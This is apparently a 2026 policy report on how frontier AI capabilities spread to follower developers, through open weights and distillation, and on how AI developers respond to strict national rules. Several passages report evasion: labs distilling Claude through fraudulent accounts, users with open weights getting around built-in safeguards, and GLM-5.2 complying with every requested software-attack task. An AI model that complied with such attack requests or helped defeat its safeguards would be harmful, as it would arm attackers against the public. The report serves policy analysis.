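Open weights are most useful to followers that are further behind. A company in Seoul or Paris can download GLM-5.2 and train it further for a small fraction of the original cost. This brings the company close to the level of the Chinese developers, but no closer to the frontier than they are.

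Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers and any reasoning that comes with them. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to distil a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms.

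A shortage of computing power is the main obstacle to catching up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, partly because of controls on chip exports. Research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power. Parrack suggests that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast. If that is right, and Chinese developers still stay within a few months of the frontier, they must be learning much of what they know from the leaders or using their chips better.

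### How much distillation explains

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. They cover at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to SCSP's summary. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million of them to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. The US president's science adviser has also accused Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

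Anthropic argues that computing power is democracies' greatest advantage and that distillation helps China stay close despite that advantage. The company competes with the developers it accuses, so it has an interest in the question, but it is also the only party that can see the traffic to its models.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to which developer is ahead. DeepSeek accounts for well under 1 percent of them, yet CAISI found its V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to May 2026. Z.ai, which made the strongest open-weight model of June, is not among the four companies. Neither fact rules out that copying helped these developers, since a developer can learn a lot from a small number of well-chosen answers and may have taken others from OpenAI or Google. But if copying from Claude explained most of China's progress, the companies that copied most should have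 the strongest models. SCSP itself warns that a shrinking gap does not prove that distillation shrank it, and it credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

Kimi K3's results were uneven, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why it did so badly on the hardest cyberattacks. A student model learns from its teacher's answers, and American developers block many requests for attack code. A model trained on those answers might therefore be strong at building web pages but weak at the tasks that leading developers block. Alternatively, Moonshot may have focused its training on web pages. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what was in the training data, which Moonshot has not disclosed.

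The share of a follower's progress that comes from copying the leader matters for safety policy because it determines what would happen if the leader slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers get from their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. If the leader paused with a six-month lead, a follower that depended on its own research would overtake it, while one that depended on copying could catch up with the models already on sale but would then have to continue more slowly on its own. If distillation explains a lot of Chinese progress, American developers can pause for longer than the size of the gap suggests, and they could extend the pause further by blocking the false accounts used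 for distillation.

### What a gap of a few months allows

A leading developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. These safeguards protect the public only until someone releases a similar model without them. If a follower releases open weights, that happens as soon as it catches up, because users who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI points out. Some models comply with dangerous requests without any workaround. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software.

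The estimates for 2026 suggest that a leader's safeguards against misuse hold for between four and eight months after a model comes out. That time is useful because software companies can use the leader's model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good, although the British institute's figures show that the time has fallen by about a third since 2025. The delay is much less useful against a biological threat, where the defence might be a new vaccine or a stockpile of masks.

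If a developer spends two months testing a finished model and tells governments when testing starts, governments have two more months to prepare than if they had heard on release day. If the developer never releases the model, rivals can't distil it, and the gap may grow. Theft would shrink the gap to the time it takes to copy a file, which is why Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal the weights.

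A government behind the frontier can't do much lawmaking in six months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from draft to law in force. Any powers a government intends to use against a new danger therefore have to exist before the danger does. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reaches this conclusion for Europe, finding the legal text mostly adequate and calling for an AI Office that can itself test models for cyberattack skills. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public and shared it with selected organisations, the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks of a roughly six-month window asking for access.

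CEPS would also place duties on websites, such as Hugging Face, that distribute open-weight models. This might slow casual misuse, but CEPS concedes that copies would remain on other sites. The developer that first publishes the weights has far more control over how long the leader's safeguards last, and at present that developer is usually Chinese. A decision in Beijing to delay or withhold the release of weights with dangerous cyber abilities would give defenders in every country more time than any EU rule on downloads could.

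## What strict national rules did in other industries

The EU's rules for AI models are too new for anyone to show statistically whether they spread abroad or drive activity away. Governments have regulated factories, cars and websites for much longer, and researchers have measured how companies responded. Most companies neither moved away nor applied the whole strict rule everywhere, but there are important exceptions of both kinds.

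### When factories moved

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies of the effects of environmental rules and concludes that strict rules increase imports of polluting goods, but only slightly. For example, Levinson and Taylor followed American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. When an industry's pollution-control costs rose by 1 percent, its net imports rose by 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. In their own study of 42 countries from 1996 to 2011, Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that a 10 percent wider gap in energy prices raised imports by 0.2 percent.

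The main weakness of this research is that strictness is hard to measure. Many studies measure it by what companies spend on pollution control, but only surviving companies report their spending, so the figures leave out companies that a rule forced to close.

Effects within a single country are larger. During the 1980s, counties in New York State that came under strict federal air-quality rules attracted about 63 percent fewer relocating plants than other counties. Another study found that such counties across the United States lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, or 3.4 percent of the country's manufacturing employment. Some of those jobs probably moved to other counties, so the national loss was smaller. A company that moves to the next county can keep most of its customers and suppliers, so these figures are probably an upper limit for moves abroad.

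Some battery recycling moved from the United States to Mexico after American rules tightened. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, while Mexico kept a limit equal to the old American one. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) compared air near American plants that exceeded the new limit with air near plants that already met it. Lead fell sharply near the plants over the limit, most of which recycled batteries. But American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled between 2009 and 2014, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU. In Mexican public hospitals that mainly serve the poor, about 12 percent of babies had a low birthweight before the change. That share rose by about 5 percentage points among mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant, relative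 to mothers slightly farther away.

The researchers chose this industry partly because it had detailed data and a sudden change in the law. Their study therefore shows that relocation can be large and harmful, but not how often it happens.

### Carbon prices and the companies that stayed

Since 2005 the EU's Emissions Trading System has required power stations and large factories to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which had to hold permits. If the regulated companies had moved emissions abroad, Europe's share of their total should have fallen relative to its share at the other companies. The researchers found no such shift and ruled out a leakage rate above 14 percent. The regulated companies also cut their emissions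 outside Europe, possibly because they introduced cleaner technology everywhere.

The study has two main gaps. It covers only moves within a company, so it would miss a European steelmaker losing customers to a foreign rival. It also covers years when staying in Europe cost little. Heavy industry received more free permits than it needed until 2012, according to Bruegel, a Brussels research institute. The system still cut emissions by 10 percent by 2012 without measurable economic harm, according to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*. Recent changes have been more expensive for companies, though the Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) describes the cost as manageable.

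*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) combined studies from several countries. Forecasting models gave an average leakage rate of 27 percent, but studies of actual data found no significant effect on trade in goods or on emissions moved within companies. They did find a significant effect on investment, with companies opening more subsidiaries in places without a carbon price. This result comes from only four studies, but it makes sense because a company can choose a new site more easily than it can move an existing plant.

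Leakage also occurred where borders were easy to cross. After California and a group of eastern states put a price on carbon from electricity, power companies imported more electricity from neighbouring states. In China's regional trial schemes, companies moved emissions and investment to other regions even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne.

Most factories stay because moving costs more than complying. The average American manufacturing plant spent 0.4 percent of its turnover on environmental rules in 2005, according to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, and even paper mills, steelworks and refineries spent only about 1 percent. Differences in wages, transport and raw materials usually matter more. Battery recycling was probably an exception because the new lead limit was expensive to meet and trucks could carry the batteries to existing plants in Mexico.

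### Cars and the California effect

California has long had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. The political scientist David Vogel, who made the term "California effect" well known in his book *Trading Up* (1995), argued that companies that had to meet a strict standard in one place lobbied for similar rules elsewhere. A popular account instead holds that carmakers built every car to California's standard because it was too expensive to build two versions of each. Frankenreiter (2022) points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel did not suggest carmakers changed the cars they sold in states with weaker rules.

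The history of American cars fits Vogel's version better. For years manufacturers sold separate "California" and "49-state" versions of many models. California's standards reached other drivers largely through legislation. Congress tightened the national limits in 1990, and more than a dozen states adopted California's rules, as federal law allowed. But this route depends on the national government. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for several of California's newest vehicle rules, and California sued.

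Similar rules also spread between countries. China and India based their emission limits on European ones, and German carmakers that already fitted catalytic converters for American customers had less to fear from stricter limits at home. In a 2012 statistical study, Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries which exported more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter standards. But this correlation doesn't prove that exports were the cause, since a government that wants a modern car industry may both promote exports and tighten standards. The ICCT (2017), a research group on clean transport, examined whether companies that meet a strict standard early gain an advantage if other markets adopt it later.

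Countries can also copy a rule without getting the behaviour it requires. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their emissions only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road instead of in the laboratory.

### Data protection outside Europe

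The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people in Europe rights over the personal data companies hold about them, and covers foreign companies that serve or monitor them. It does not apply when an American website serves an American visitor, so any change in how those sites treat those visitors would be evidence of a Brussels effect.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked about 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. It counted how many outside services, such as advertising networks, each homepage contacted and how many of those set a cookie, a small file that identifies a returning visitor. The table shows the immediate change when the law took effect.

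| Website | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside services contacted | Services that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites outside the law's reach therefore changed about 30 percent as much as European sites with European visitors. The absolute change was small. These sites contacted about 15 outside services on average, so a fall of 2.2 percent means they dropped about one service for every three sites. The change was also brief. By November 2018, the sites contacted more services than they had before the law. Their cookie use also returned to its old level, then fell again in the autumn, when Apple's and Mozilla's browsers began to block more tracking.

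The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of unaffected websites, so another event in May 2018 could explain part of the change. The researchers also had to infer each site's audience from its address, language and traffic. Some sites in the bottom row may have had European visitors, and their operators may have been unsure whether the law applied to them.

Frankenreiter collected weekly versions of the privacy policies of 693 popular websites between late 2017 and October 2019. Between April and July 2018, policies shown to Americans grew by 17 percent on average, compared with 60 percent for those shown to Europeans. About 37 percent of the policies shown to Americans gained no new text. Most companies that adapted their policies to the GDPR reserved at least some of the new protections for Europeans. Commentators often cite the worldwide changes announced by Google and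 Facebook as proof of a Brussels effect, but Frankenreiter calls them outliers in an article for ProMarket.

Privacy policies are weaker evidence than tracker counts because companies may not do what they promise. One of Frankenreiter's comparisons also uses 67 services that already had separate European versions, which could treat Europeans differently at little extra cost.

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) appears to contradict him, finding that 75 percent of the firms in its sample used the same privacy policy for American and European customers. But a shared policy can still give extra rights only to Europeans, so the same text does not guarantee the same treatment.

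The results are easier to reconcile because the studies measured different things. A website can remove a tracker for everyone with one change to its code, but a right to request or delete personal data creates work each time a customer uses it. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, Marotta-Wurgler said firms were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide. Tracking can also fall slightly on average even if most websites change nothing for Americans.

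An EU office was the strongest predictor that a firm would give Americans GDPR-style protections. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. A few companies instead withheld their products from Europeans, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, which blocked European readers when the law took effect.

### What the GDPR cost at home

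A strict rule can also harm local companies without making anyone abroad safer. Janssen and colleagues studied about four million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps. But the law affected app developers around the world, so the researchers had no good comparison group. Many of the lost apps also had few users, although a new app can become popular later.

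Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. In an early version of their study, the number of deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. The study covered only a short period, when some investors may have postponed deals until they understood the law.

Larger companies can absorb compliance costs more easily. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* cites a PwC survey in which 68 percent of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on compliance. Even $1 million could ruin a start-up, but it would be negligible for Google. The law also made websites partly responsible for their suppliers' violations, which gave them a reason to choose large, established suppliers.

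Peukert and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect, Google lost about 2.6 percent of the websites it served, but its share of the web services market rose from 29.7 to 29.9 percent because many competitors lost more. This raised a standard measure of market concentration by 1.7 percent. An earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, which followed only the most popular websites, found a rise of 17 percent. The evidence that the GDPR favoured large companies is stronger than the evidence that it favoured foreign ones, since several of the advertising companies that lost market share to Google were also American.

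Gilman and Wagman (2024) warn that researchers have studied the costs of privacy rules much more than their benefits. The evidence of benefits may therefore be slight partly because there has been too little research on them.

The AI Act will probably burden small companies less, because its heaviest duties apply only to the most capable models. But a European developer that trained such a model would have to spread the cost of compliance over far fewer customers than Google has.

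### Landmines: a treaty without the leading powers

Governments can also agree on a strict rule without the countries that matter most. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibits its members from using, producing, stockpiling or trading anti-personnel landmines. Canada and other middle powers led the negotiations alongside campaign groups, and more than 160 countries joined, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

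Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty may also have influenced countries that didn't join. *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), by the political scientist Adam Bower, argues that the treaty changed expectations even among non-members. In 2014, the United States adopted a policy close to the treaty's terms, with an exception for the Korean peninsula.

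These figures cannot show how much the treaty achieved, because several wars ended in the same period, casualty records are incomplete, and the United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty.

The Mine Ban Treaty had much less influence once governments thought they needed antipersonnel mines. Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the treaty because they feared Russia.

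A similar AI treaty among middle powers would start from a weaker position because they have no frontier models to give up, while members of the Mine Ban Convention had their own mines to destroy.

### Ozone: trade bans against non-members

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave countries a stronger reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990, members had to ban imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, unless those countries could show they met its limits. Later rules also covered exports to non-members and some products containing the chemicals. Each new member therefore made staying out more expensive. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and writers on the treaty often credit the trade measures. By 2009, every member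 of the United Nations had joined.

The effect of the trade bans is hard to separate from that of other causes. Poorer members had an extra ten years to comply and received money from a shared fund. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits and was developing substitutes. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and pressed other governments to agree to the treaty. Because the leading power supported the rule from the start, the Protocol is a poor guide to what middle powers could achieve against American opposition.

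The Protocol also benefits from unusually good detection. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Air sampling can't detect whether an AI developer has skipped a safety test.

The EU now uses a milder trade measure to prevent carbon leakage. Since 1 January 2026, according to ICAP, large importers of certain goods have had to account for the carbon emitted in making them, so that imports face a similar carbon cost to European products. The scheme is too new for researchers to have measured its effect, but in the forecasts that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges of this kind reduced leakage by about 8 percentage points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from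 28 to 3 percent if China joined the EU's effort.

### What predicts spread or shift

Four features explain much of the difference between these cases: how easily the activity can move, how cheaply a company can sell different versions of its product in different markets, how much of the market the rule covers, and how well regulators can enforce it. The scores in the table are rough judgements of how much each feature favours the spread of safer practices in frontier AI.

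| Feature | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Battery recycling and new investment moved, but most existing factories stayed | Customers rarely move, and middle powers have few training runs to lose | Good for rules on sales, poor for rules on training |
| Divisibility | Carmakers sold two versions, and many websites gave Europeans extra rights | Reports and filters are easy to confine to one market, but training data and the security of the weights are not | Mixed |
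| Market share | Trade bans worked better as more countries joined, and carbon leakage falls in models with wider participation | The EU is a valuable market, but most middle powers matter little alone | Moderate for the EU, poor for most others |
| Enforcement | Volkswagen cheated on a known test, while air monitors exposed illegal CFCs | The EU has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and methods for testing models are immature | Poor so far |

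Divisibility gets a mixed score because it varies by duty. The GDPR evidence fits Siegmann and Anderljung's argument that companies will keep measures such as human review local because the cost of those measures grows with the number of users.

Pollution is an imperfect comparison for AI because carbon emissions add up. A climate rule that loses 14 percent of its benefit to leakage still achieves the other 86 percent, but a single careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if ten others were careful. On the other hand, only a few companies train frontier models, so a rule that changed the practices of three or four of them could reduce AI risk much more than changing three or four factories would reduce emissions.

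Carmakers and governments also had decades to adjust to one another's standards, whereas AI followers now match a frontier model's abilities within months. A safeguard that took five years to spread would arrive long after the model it was meant for, but a lasting habit of testing could still protect people from later models.

Vogel's account of the car industry suggests another way for a strict rule to spread. Developers that already have to meet European requirements could ask Washington to impose similar ones on their American competitors. In October 2026, OpenAI supported measures that would bind every frontier developer, which shows that a company may want such rules, though European law may not have been the reason. Chinese competition could make developers less inclined to ask, because an American law would not bind a Chinese developer that stayed out of the American market.

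## Release records and bans: how AI developers treat strict markets

In other industries, most companies followed a strict rule where it applied and changed little elsewhere. For AI developers, launch dates now show when they delayed or withheld a model in a strict market, and a few national bans show what they were willing to change to get back in.

### The record of 375 releases

The largest count is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The share for the UK was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent for the EU and 15 percent for the UK.

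UK users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index at the time, and EU users waited only once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic withheld the web version of Claude 3 Opus from them. European programmers could still build on the model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the developers had grown from research groups into businesses with legal departments and a reason to sell widely. It also suggests that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. But some of the most capable models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos, went only to selected organisations. GovAI thinks American security policy, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, may now restrict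 European access more than European regulation does.

### What caused the delays

For each delay, the researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main reason. They attributed 56 of 68 cases to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and stated no cause for the other three. The total of 68 seems to include a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 releases are about 41 and 26, which add up to roughly 68. If so, developers delayed or withheld between 8 and 11 percent of all releases in the EU mainly because of regulation.

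GovAI calls these judgements tentative. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that also had other causes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reported that commentators had linked delays at Apple to the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law), at OpenAI to the AI Act and at Meta to the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so they could have delayed releases in 2024 only if companies were anticipating them.

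According to GovAI, data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its data cover only ten months of the Act's duties for these models and end before the Commission could enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

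The UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet the two markets had different rates of delay. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to say how it applied to language models. If that is right, a government could avoid some delays by giving clear guidance early, without weakening the law.

These figures don't show whether any model became safer, because the researchers recorded when models became available, not how developers trained or tested them. A developer could spend a ten-week delay on legal advice and then launch the same model, or make a model safer for everyone before launch without any delay. Most of the regulatory delays concerned personal data, so any changes developers made during them probably had little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe,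 study says*, John Lidiard, one of the researchers, makes the narrower point that policymakers should take delayed access into account when they design AI rules.

Withholding an open-weight model from a market may not keep it out. Since 2024, Meta's licences for Llama models that handle images have excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Law-abiding companies will respect the exclusion, but a criminal can still download a copy.

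### An industry survey with larger numbers

ACT | The App Association, a trade group, reports far more disruption. It represents small technology companies, though Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple, which has its own disputes with EU regulators. The group commissioned the polling firm TechnoMetrica to survey 557 small technology companies in the EU and UK in August and September 2025. In its *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 46 percent reported minor delays in getting AI tools compared with other regions, and 14 percent reported significant delays.

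The 60 percent in this survey and GovAI's 11 percent could both be right, because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of releases. If a company wants ten models and each has an independent 11 percent chance of arriving late, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69 percent. The survey also covers a wider range of tools, and one member the group quotes complained about Apple's products.

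Nearly 60 percent of the European companies and 44 percent of the American ones, which face no comparable federal law, also blamed regulation for delays to their own products (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The difference of about 15 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60 percent alone, although companies in the two regions may differ in other ways.

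The App Association's cost estimate is weaker still. In its executive summary, the group estimates that a European company loses $78,000 in savings from a three-month delay and $313,000 from a year's delay. It multiplied a typical company's operating costs by the share of companies that save money with AI, the share that face delays and two assumed factors, but left out how much companies save. Including the survey's median saving of 8.9 percent would reduce the loss to about $7,000 for three months and $28,000 for a year.

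The summary also omits that 61 percent of the European companies expected regulation to speed up the use of AI by creating clarity and trust, while only 16 percent expected it to slow it. An opinion article by two lawyers for the FII Institute gives figures that match the survey's more alarming ones but doesn't name the trade group as their source. The article adds a more concrete case of withholding, in which OpenEvidence, an American medical AI service, left the EU and UK and cited regulatory risk.

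### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A sudden ban shows more directly what a developer will do to keep a market. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates some of its concerns, including false statements about people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after meeting conditions the Garante had set on 11 April.

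Most of OpenAI's changes applied only to Italy or Europe:

- **Italy only:** a tool to check users' ages when they signed up, as ThePrint reported, and a welcome page with links to the new privacy information.
- **The EU:** a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, which Cyprus Mail (2023) also described. It required people to supply evidence, including the prompts that had produced information about them.
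- **Partly worldwide:** fuller information about how OpenAI uses personal data. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante said that this was for Europeans and "in some cases" for people elsewhere.

Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave all users a switch that turned off their chat history and kept new conversations out of training. The company denied that Italy's ban had prompted the change, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT now lets you keep your chats private from prying AIs*, but the timing suggests that Italian pressure may at least have hastened it. The switch was easy to offer everywhere because it was the same software in every country.

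These measures gave people more control over their data but did not limit what the model could do. AI providers have since come to vary such controls routinely by country. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers use separate policies, regional sections and supplementary documents. OpenAI, for example, has a privacy policy for Europe, and Anthropic's policy has a section for Brazil.

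### What the ban did to Italian users

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ban as a natural experiment. They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50 percent less likely to release a finished piece of software on the first two working days of the ban, but then recovered. The researchers found no clear effect on programmers who listed no organisation, or on broader measures of activity.

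Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On Google's relative scale of search interest, searches about virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose 52 points above the expected level on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9 percent, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. The data can't show how many of these people reached ChatGPT.

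The researchers later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different result. They added Spain, followed more than 36,000 programmers for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. However, the daily chance that an Italian programmer closed an "issue" (a reported fault or task) fell from about 1.4 to 1 percent. Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10 percent more likely to produce any work on the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily correct.

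The second paper is better evidence because it has a larger sample and more checks, but both cover less than two weeks of the ban, and programmers could still use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a long ban on every frontier model would do. They do suggest that a government can briefly block one service without much economic harm, partly because determined users can get around the block.

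### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. The Court of Rome (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge on 18 March 2026 and annulled the whole decision.

The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. As PPC Land explains, the GDPR gives a company based in the EU one lead regulator, in the country of its main base. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The court ruled that the Garante should then have handed over its unfinished case, as other national regulators had done.

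A developer can therefore change its regulator by opening an office, without moving research or giving up customers. OpenAI registered the Dublin company six days before the Italian ban, so the registration was not a response to the ban. But the case shows how a purely legal move can weaken enforcement. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT.

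The Irish regulator achieved more through negotiation and the threat of court action. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it gave people clearer notices and a better way to object, removed identifying details from data and filtered the model's output. In August 2024 the regulator took X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases, unusually, a regulator affected the training data of a model sold worldwide. But it was trying to protect Europeans' privacy, and leaving out their posts would not make Grok less able to help with a cyberattack.

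### The blocks on Grok in Southeast Asia

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines did so within the week.

X had already limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced two further restrictions. Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. X would also stop users from generating new images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only in countries where such images were illegal. This second restriction was a clear case of splitting. All three governments restored access by 1 February, after the company promised further safeguards.

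The three countries were not solely responsible for the worldwide change. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, according to the lawyers Heywood and Znaty, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. Apple and Google were also under pressure to remove the app from their stores. Losing Indonesian users for a few weeks probably worried X less than the prospect of similar action in Britain and the United States.

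The restrictions were also incomplete, because X had mainly added filters to one way of using the model. After the announcement, journalists could still produce such images with Grok's separate app and website. Italy's regulator, the Garante, took a milder approach. It warned users of Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app for making fake nude images, and reminded providers of their duty to design their services responsibly (Garante, 2026).

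### Restrictions on DeepSeek

After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the company collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores when the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

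DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025, after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and appointed a local representative. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. DeepSeek stopped those transfers, published a privacy policy in Korean with a section on Korean law, and let users keep their prompts out of training. Downloads resumed in late April.

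DeepSeek later made a small concession in Italy too, promising clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers. The Italian competition authority then closed its case in January 2026, but the promise did not satisfy the separate demands about personal data from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

Australia, Taiwan and several other governments also banned DeepSeek from official devices, mainly out of concern that data would reach the Chinese state. A new privacy policy could not remove that concern, so the bans gave DeepSeek little reason to change anything.

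All these restrictions applied to DeepSeek's own service. Anyone in Rome or Seoul could still download the open-weight model and run it on a private computer, or use a copy hosted by an American company. A local copy sends no data to China, which largely solves the privacy problem but leaves the risk of misuse.

### Mostly local changes, and few to the model

The table sorts the main cases by how the developer responded and what it changed.

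| Case | Response | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus in the EU, 2024 | Withholding of the web version for 71 days | No known change to the model |
| Llama models that handle images, from 2024 | Withholding by licence | Licence terms |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Withholding for four weeks, then mostly splitting | Privacy terms, data controls and an age check |
| Meta and X in Ireland, 2024–25 | Mostly splitting | Use of Europeans' posts in training, and some filters at Meta |
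| Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026 | Worldwide change and splitting | Content filters |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Splitting | Privacy terms and data transfers |
| DeepSeek in Italy, from 2025 | No change that satisfied the privacy regulator | Warnings about false answers, in a separate case |

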